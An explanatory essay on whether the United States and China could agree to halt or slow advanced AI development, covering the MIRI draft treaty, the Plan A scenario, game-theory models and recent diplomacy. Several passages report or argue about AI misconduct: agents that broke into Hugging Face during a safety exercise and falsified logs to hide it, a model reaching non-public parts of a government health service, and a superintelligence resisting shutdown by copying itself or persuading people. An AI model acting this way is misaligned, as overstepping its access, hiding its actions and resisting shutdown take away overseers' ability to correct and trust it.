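# Can States Reach and Keep an Agreement to Halt Advanced AI Development?

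## What would an agreement to halt advanced AI development require?

An agreement to halt advanced AI development would be a deal between states to stop the work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. No states have made one. "Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of their time and those planned to surpass them. Companies build these systems through training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, using huge amounts of data and thousands of specialised chips, until the model does well at a very wide range of tasks. Several leading companies say they are aiming for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work.

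The main reason people give for a halt is the risk of loss of control, a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop them. Any goals a model has come from its training rather than from code written by engineers, and nobody can yet inspect them reliably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. A government could also want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the danger of war.

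### Kinds of limit

A halt is a stop that lasts until stated safety conditions are met. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. A pause is a stop with an agreed end date. The best-known request for something like this is the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

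A slowdown limits the speed of progress without stopping it. In July 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (research that AI systems themselves carry out) through international coordination. A ban on particular uses does not limit development. Two states could promise never to attack each other's power grids with AI and still train stronger models every year. MIRI's *Summary* of its own proposal has the United States and China begin with such a promise and leaves limits on training to a later stage.

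These limits also differ in legal form. A treaty binds its parties under international law, but it is slow to make. In the United States, for example, the Senate must consent by a two-thirds vote. A political declaration states what governments intend. Leaders can issue one at the end of a summit, and a successor can drop it without breaking any law. In one such declaration, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but they did not agree to any limits. Most arms control treaties do let states withdraw, however, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would too, with twelve months' notice.

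### A halt: the MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a paper that includes the full text of a proposed treaty, in fifteen articles with commentary. A conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), followed in July 2026. The United States and China would lead the agreement. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and every decision would need both countries' consent. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers, oversee monitoring and propose changes to the limits. Other states would join later.

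The central limit is on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

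The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone could already download in 2025. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using models like these but could not train new ones at that scale. The ceiling uses compute as a stand-in for capability because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

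A fixed compute limit would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for three years under the treaty, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would match the capability of a run that took 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, when the treaty was signed. That is well above 10²⁵, a level that only about thirty models had exceeded by 2025.

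The agreement would therefore limit research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and "normally a bad idea". It would restrict work on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough for interviews and whistleblower schemes to be of some use.

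The rest of the monitoring covers chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared facility within 120 days and stay open to inspectors. The technical body would also watch chip factories and approve transfers. The 16-chip threshold fits the compute limits because 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴. Anyone below the threshold would be too slow to break the ban unless they learned to train one model across many small clusters, so that research is on the restricted list.

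The halt would have no end date and could last decades. The proposal suggests lifting it once alignment research, the effort to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend, has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. The proposal leaves the details open, which is a gap because each condition is a matter of judgment on which Washington and Beijing could differ.

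Under the voting rule, any lasting change to the limits needs the approval of both governments, so either can keep the halt in force. Either can also block tighter limits, except for emergency changes that lapse after thirty days. If algorithms keep improving despite the research ban, unchanged limits will allow more capable AI each year.

### A slowdown with stops: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, released Plan A, a scenario told year by year. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, in which a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario, reports that its authors see a 3 to 15% chance of anything like it happening.

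In the scenario Hamamoto describes, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Large data-centre owners and their suppliers declare the chips they have bought and sold, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while people keep using existing models. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Training restarts in 2030 with nearly all research open to view. The two countries then together raise a shared limit on AI capability, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and capability advances stop again. Vast numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, then work on alignment. In 2040 regulators let a careful advance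 to superintelligence resume.

Plan A is mostly a slowdown, with a short stop in 2029 and a long one from 2035. It calls the second stop a pause but sets no fixed end for it. In the plan's scenario, the alignment work succeeds in 2040. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the stop may go on indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the group that wrote Plan A.

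Plan S, considered as an alternative to Plan A, would halt AI development in 2029 and keep it halted. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reproduces passages arguing that even a well-run shutdown might collapse within a decade or so and leave the world in another race. According to these passages, people should prefer the shutdown if they expect the deal to last and doubt that more capable AIs would help much with safety, and Plan A if they think the deal is fragile and scaling up is safe and useful. Scher and colleagues favor a shutdown. They doubt that early human-level AIs would be trustworthy or controllable enough to do the alignment work, and call relying on them an irresponsible gamble.

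Plan A also makes its own collapse more dangerous the longer it lasts. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the plan holds back software while the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI systems that automate AI research could run on all those chips. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute would make the resulting burst of progress about five times faster, which gives 25 times faster in 2033 and some 600 times in 2040. Kokotajlo, talking to Lawfare in August 2026, guessed at a factor of three for each tenfold increase, or roughly ten times faster by 2033. That is still a large speed-up, and the plan calls for the new data centres to be destroyed if the deal fails. The MIRI draft, which restricts work on better chips and keeps training small,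 would allow much less computing power to build up.

### Why the United States and China

Both plans would let any country join, and Axios' *First look* at Plan A quotes its recommendation for a deal among "all major world powers". But both start with the United States and China, mainly because no other country is close to them in AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

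The distribution of AI hardware also suggests that an agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China. In the scenario, as Forethought reports it, the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8%. The few firms that design or make the chips are in those two countries or in places that depend heavily on one of them, especially Taiwan. A coalition that included both countries could offer other states security and access to AI, or threaten them with sanctions, in a way that neither could alone.

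It is less clear whether the United States and China must act at the same time. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He told 80,000 Hours that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, the six-month figure understates how much time the United States could gain by acting alone.

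### Two models of the choice

Each government's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, offers two simple models. In both, states A and B choose between restraint and racing, which means developing AI at full speed, and accepting less safety, to be first or to avoid falling behind. The numbers show how each state ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

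The first model is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police tempt separately to betray each other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1), and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. A promise alone doesn't change this, since each side gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by making a state that races lose more than it gains.

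The second model is the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each is tempted to chase a hare instead if he doubts the others.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each state now ranks mutual restraint above racing alone, perhaps because it thinks the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built. If B restrains itself, A prefers to do the same (4 against 3), and if B races, A prefers to race (2 against 1). Either mutual restraint or a race is therefore stable once both states expect it.

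A's better choice depends on how likely B is to restrain itself. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and *p* is that probability, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. But if restraining itself while B races would be a disaster for A, worth −8 instead of 1, *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Two governments that sincerely prefer a halt may then still race if each is only 80% sure that the other will restrain itself. In this model, a reliable way of checking compliance matters more than penalties.

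### Agreement, compliance and effect

The tables leave out most of what a negotiator would have to settle. They show "restraint" as a single box, but real terms favour one side or the other. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft gives up the American lead in AI, and Plan A lets China nearly catch up. States might therefore fail to agree on terms even if both would rather not race.

Even if both states sign the agreement, they may not comply with it. Either could resume forbidden work in secret or in the open, which is called breakout.

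An agreement's effectiveness is the degree to which compliance with it prevents harm, compared with what would have happened without the agreement. Every party could comply fully with the MIRI draft and still face superintelligence if someone outside the agreement found a method that needs few chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article they propose, from naval limits in 1922 to chemical weapons inspections, but warn that precedent shows only that states can put such measures into practice, not that they will work on AI.

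## Why has shared concern about catastrophe not produced agreed limits?

Between November 2023 and December 2026, governments issued several joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI, but none of them limits what a country or company may build.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophic harm and is still the most direct of these texts about the danger. Its signatories, including the United States and China, committed to studying the risks together, sharing what they learned and holding more summits, but each country would make its own safety policy.

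In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security.

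Since then the most important talks have been between Washington and Beijing. Their officials had met on AI only once under President Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

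On September 25, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government committed to slowing or stopping any work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

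Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a November 10 speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This was an American expectation, not an agreed agenda. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither item, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Exchanging practices would also leave each government free to release a model that had failed its tests.

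Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", but VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that both countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

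Britain wants a text with more signatories. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, says that Andy Burnham will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which limits how capable AI may become. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so British law may have to wait for the compact. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, which is another obstacle.

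It is unclear whether the US-Chinese dialogue has met since September. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave November 27 as the confirmed date of the next round, but as of December 5, neither government appeared to have published an account of a meeting.

### Why Washington and Beijing reject a slowdown

Trump's main reason for not agreeing to limits is to preserve the American lead. Weeks before the September summit, he asked American companies not to slow down so that the country would stay ahead of China, according to Mint. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC, "We must stay ahead." He said that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

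Trump and his officials also object on grounds of money and sovereignty. Trump told Fox News after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

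A treaty that stopped China too would partly answer the objection that the United States would lose its lead by halting. It would not answer the financial objection, since investors would lose about as much from a mutual halt as from an American one. It would strengthen the sovereignty objection, because a halt that anyone could trust would probably require foreign inspectors in American data centres.

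Chinese leaders put more weight on control. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House, "We have both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. But Beijing has not taken up calls to slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2026 for pacing the most advanced work and said this would need cooperation between the two countries. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called his warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had also argued that China should be actively prevented from becoming the dominant AI power.

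Trump and Beijing each described the call for restraint as a trick to help the other side. Beijing points to American policy as evidence. An editorial in China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of advocating cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in September, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kratsios had ruled out that kind of forum.

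Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Judging by public statements, the two countries may have held the same position on the speed of AI development.

### Different fears lead to different limits

Nearly all these texts use the word "risk", but it can refer to at least three dangers. A government that fears loss of control has reason to worry about its own companies' models as well as foreign ones, so it can see the sense in a limit on training. A government that mainly fears misuse, such as terrorists or criminals using AI to attack a power grid, will care more about who can get hold of a model and may see no need to stop training. A government that fears its rival's dominance wants to stop only the rival, and may prefer no limit to one that binds both sides equally.

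The September talks showed some of these differences. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). ETTV America's *美中官員先會面 貝森特:討論設立美中AI對話機制* reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written about AI's effects on political security and the danger of large leaks of secrets. A halt to training would do little about censorship or leaks, because existing models can write political material and search stolen files.

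Two months later, Bessent was describing Chinese models themselves as the danger. He could fear both runaway agents and Chinese hackers, but the remedies conflict. Faster development makes losing control of a very capable system more likely, but it may help defend against an attack with a Chinese model.

The American and Chinese governments both fear accidents that cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If agents like these broke into a Chinese system, Beijing could mistake the intrusion for an American attack. Neither government wants that, which may be why they could agree on a warning channel. The channel would not require either government to change what it builds.

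### How likely and how soon

Governments that fear the same catastrophe can still disagree about how close it is. Burnham warned on November 30 that the world might be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Less than two weeks earlier, at the summit in Shenzhen, Trump had called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. A leader who thinks the danger is small or decades away will see little reason to accept the sacrifices of a halt today.

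The evidence so far does not settle how dangerous advanced AI is. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. People who expect loss of control see this as an early example of it. Others can point out that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records and conclude that companies can manage such faults. In 1946, by contrast, diplomats had photographs of Hiroshima and did not have to argue about whether an atomic bomb would work.

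Bargaining makes the disagreement harder to resolve. A government that admits it is frightened also tells its rival that it would accept poor terms. Each side therefore has a reason to sound calmer than it is, and neither can be sure the other's calm is sincere. Governments are also divided internally. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, while the White House was calling for faster development.

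### A freeze fixes a ranking

Even if the two governments agreed about the danger, they would still have to decide where each country would stand when development stopped, and any answer would favor one of them.

The Plan A scenario starts with 80% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 8% in China. A freeze on all chip stocks would keep that ten-to-one ratio, and so would a rule that each country shut down half its chips. An equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to shut down nine tenths of its chips. All three are forms of mutual restraint, but Washington would prefer either of the first two and Beijing the third. The MIRI draft partly avoids this dispute by capping the size of each training run. Both countries can easily reach that cap, so America's extra chips would no longer allow it to train a better model.

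The naval powers had a similar argument at the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, where Japan wanted 70% of the American battleship tonnage and the United States offered 60%. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the American delegation knew the Japanese were allowed to accept 60% and held firm until they did. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio for years. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and then demanded parity.

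Today, the country that is behind may also expect to do better by waiting. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze now would lock in a gap that Beijing expects to close. Bessent thinks that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he believes that waiting will strengthen the US position, and Chinese leaders believe that it will strengthen theirs, both will prefer to negotiate later, even though they cannot both be right.

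The United States already limits Chinese AI unilaterally. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that China's commerce ministry called the restrictions an attempt to suppress the country's AI development. If the United States now proposed a cap on training compute, Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask whether it was a safety measure or another chip restriction that China was expected to enforce on itself.

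### Why longer agreements are harder to bargain over

A ranking matters more the longer it lasts. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states find it harder to agree on terms when they expect to deal with each other far into the future. If a deal will bind for decades, small differences in its terms add up, so each state has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers. Earlier theorists had argued that a long future makes cooperation easier, because a state that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepted this only for enforcing a deal once states have chosen one.

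Fearon modelled this stage as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides pay for every day of delay until one gives in. A simplified example shows how it works. Two states must choose between two deals. Each deal is worth 3 a year to the state it favours and 2 a year to the other, and every year without a deal costs each state 2. A state can accept the worse deal now, or hold out for one more year and accept it then if the rival has not given in. Holding out costs 2. If the rival does give in, the state gains 1 a year for as long as the deal lasts. With *p* as the probability that the rival gives in and *T* as the length of the deal in years, holding out pays when

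*p* × *T* > 2.

A state should hold out over a four-year deal only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to give in, but over a twenty-year deal any chance above 10% is enough. Both states can make this calculation, so both may hold out, even though each would rather have either deal immediately than continue without one. The example leaves out governments' tendency to care less about distant years, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

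The harm from delay matters as much as the length of the deal. If the two governments think another year of racing would do 0.2 in harm rather than 2, a 1% chance that the rival gives in is enough to justify holding out over the terms of a twenty-year deal. Doubts about the danger make a halt seem unnecessary, and they also make governments more stubborn about its terms.

Fearon's argument implies that an open-ended halt like the one MIRI proposes should be among the hardest agreements to negotiate. A six-month pause should be much easier to negotiate but would achieve much less. A right to withdraw lowers the stakes of signing, but for the same reason it makes each side's promise worth less to the other.

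States have sometimes reached agreement by shortening the commitment. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely. The treaty lets only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep such weapons, and Italy, West Germany and others did not want to accept this explicit ranking for ever. The compromise, signed in 1968, was a 25-year term, after which the parties would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 they made it permanent. Fearon's argument predicts delay and hard bargaining but does not rule out a deal.

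### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control the atomic bomb failed, even though alarm about the bomb was as widely shared as for any weapon before or since. In January 1946, five months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution, which set up a commission to propose, among other things, how to eliminate atomic weapons. On June 14, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

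Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in the production of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. It could inspect any country. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan. Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but their plans put the steps in nearly the opposite order.

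| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international authority surveys uranium, inspects and takes control of dangerous plants | All states sign a ban on making, holding and using atomic bombs |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its remaining know-how | States destroy all bombs within three months of the ban taking effect, and work on a system of control continues |
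| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the Security Council's veto intact |

The order of the steps mattered because either side might break its promises halfway, and each country's plan put that risk on the other. Under the American plan, Soviet leaders would have opened their mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. If the talks had then collapsed, they would have given up secrecy, and perhaps their own bomb project, for nothing. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, of which it had about nine in mid-1946, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

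Even if the plan had been carried out in full, it would have left the United States and the Soviet Union unequal. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after their country destroyed its last one, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before learning how. The Soviet government also expected to be outvoted in any international authority, since most UN members then sided with the United States.

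The commission approved a report based on the American plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet consent. The talks continued until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Perhaps neither side would have accepted any order of steps. Stalin had put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting, and Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb on any terms, the quarrel about the order of steps was partly a cover. But the quarrel was serious enough to prevent a deal even between two governments that wanted one, because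 each plan would have exposed one side to a loss it could not reverse, and fear of the bomb did not remove that risk.

The United States and China both already train advanced AI models, so under an agreement they could both stop on the same day. Some steps would still have to come before others. China could ask the United States to lift its chip restrictions before American inspectors entered Chinese data centres, and the United States could insist on inspecting them first.

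### Why vague texts attract signatures

If long and binding agreements are hard to bargain over, a text that binds nobody should be easy to agree on, because its wording hardly affects what anyone gets. This fits the record from 2023 to 2026, when governments mostly signed texts that each could interpret in its own way.

In September the two governments used different names for the technology. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese text describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and uses "AI" throughout. This did no harm, since governments can exchange views without a shared definition. A limit on training would need one, because inspectors would have to know which systems it covered.

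"Human control" is also vague. Both presidents support it, but it could mean that a general approves an operation in advance or that an officer confirms every strike. Both militaries have reasons not to define it precisely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Pete Hegseth, who heads the American military, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Requiring an officer to confirm each strike would slow both militaries down. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. It is hard to see how anyone could while the key terms have no agreed meaning.

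Making a text vague does not always persuade governments to sign it. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the text was too vague, and the United States refused even though signing would have created no legal obligations. Governments sometimes care about what a signature implies, and an administration that rejects "global governance" can see even a text without obligations as a first concession if it comes from a global summit.

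### What talks could still build

The usual reply is that it is too soon to expect limits, because governments have to talk before they can negotiate over something they describe differently and know little about. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. McGuire, who thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, agrees that dialogue could help both governments understand the danger.

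Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. Without shared criteria, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. A halt would also need reporting duties, shared definitions and engineers in each capital who know whom to call, and the two countries could put these in place without giving up any capability.

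Talks could also go beyond accidents. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that they next address what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a step from describing risks towards setting duties, though it would still not limit development.

This reply is strongest where the problem is that the two sides understand the danger differently. Engineers from both countries who reviewed the same incident reports might come to agree on how dangerous AI agents are, or at least on what they disagree about. Talks do less to change the ranking. Two governments that understood the danger perfectly would still want different terms for a freeze, as Washington and Moscow did in 1946.

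Talks also produce information that each side can use against the other. Former American officials told Chow that the dialogue gives the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials therefore have as much reason to say little as American officials have to take part. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

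For now the AI dialogue is also tied to the trade relationship. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng run both, so AI gets senior attention but is exposed to disputes over tariffs and chips. On November 30 the United States warned its companies of growing risks in China, and Beijing replied the next day that Washington was "smearing" China's business environment, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

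## Why can racing look rational to a state that does not see the danger?

A government can sign a statement about catastrophic risk and still think that the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. Racing may then be its best choice, even if it cares about its own survival as much as any other government does. The argument has four steps:

1. A state acts on the danger it perceives, whatever the real danger is.
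2. It can see what it would gain by getting advanced AI first, and it expects the gain within a few years.
3. It thinks the chance of losing control of AI is very small.
4. Racing therefore looks better than restraint, whatever its rival does.

### What governments can and cannot see

States act on what they perceive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for the risk of war than how close anyone is to building it.

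The economic gains are easy to see, because companies already sell AI and governments already use it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. The military advantage is more doubtful. James Fearon, the bargaining theorist, argues in the same collection as Mueller that no AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or build a perfect defence against one. If he is right, the first country to develop advanced AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and could do little to coerce one. But a government that only suspects he is wrong still has a reason to want to be first.

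Nobody has yet seen a catastrophe caused by loss of control over AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience or concrete evidence of it. One benefit, they argue, is that a government that does not take superintelligence seriously is less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

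A government can also take seriously the idea that an AI system could go wrong, but think it could stop that system. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that if an AI ran out of control, Beijing might simply cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest the people responsible. That could well work on today's systems, but Rendall and colleagues object that a superintelligence would have strong reasons to prevent a shutdown, and could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. China also could not stop a system running in the United States by cutting its own power.

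In the United States, Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So both governments may put the chance of catastrophe very low, but for different reasons. Someone who thinks the whole danger is invented would need to see AI systems acting against people before changing their mind, while someone who trusts the off switch would need to see a system get around it.

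### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. State U is unconvinced of the danger and state A is alarmed by it, but both value the outcomes the same way: 100 for winning the race, 60 for mutual restraint, 20 for losing and −900 for catastrophe. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 60 to each on average.

The two states disagree only about the chance of catastrophe. U puts it at 1% if one state races and 1.3% if both do, while A puts it at 10% and 13%. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−900) = 90 to U and 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × (−900) = 0 to A. The same method gives the other values.

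| Outcome for the state | Value to U | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 90 | 0 |
| Both restrain themselves | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 47.5 | −64.8 |
| It restrains itself alone | 10.8 | −72 |

U does better by racing whether A restrains itself (90 against 60) or races (47.5 against 10.8), so U is in a prisoner's dilemma. A is in a trust dilemma. It prefers restraint if U also restrains itself (60 against 0), but it prefers to race if U races (−64.8 against −72). If A restrains itself while U races, A faces a 10% chance of catastrophe and certain defeat otherwise. Racing too raises the chance of catastrophe to 13% but gives A an even chance of winning if the world survives.

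U races, so A races. A expects this to be a disaster and does it anyway, because of what U believes.

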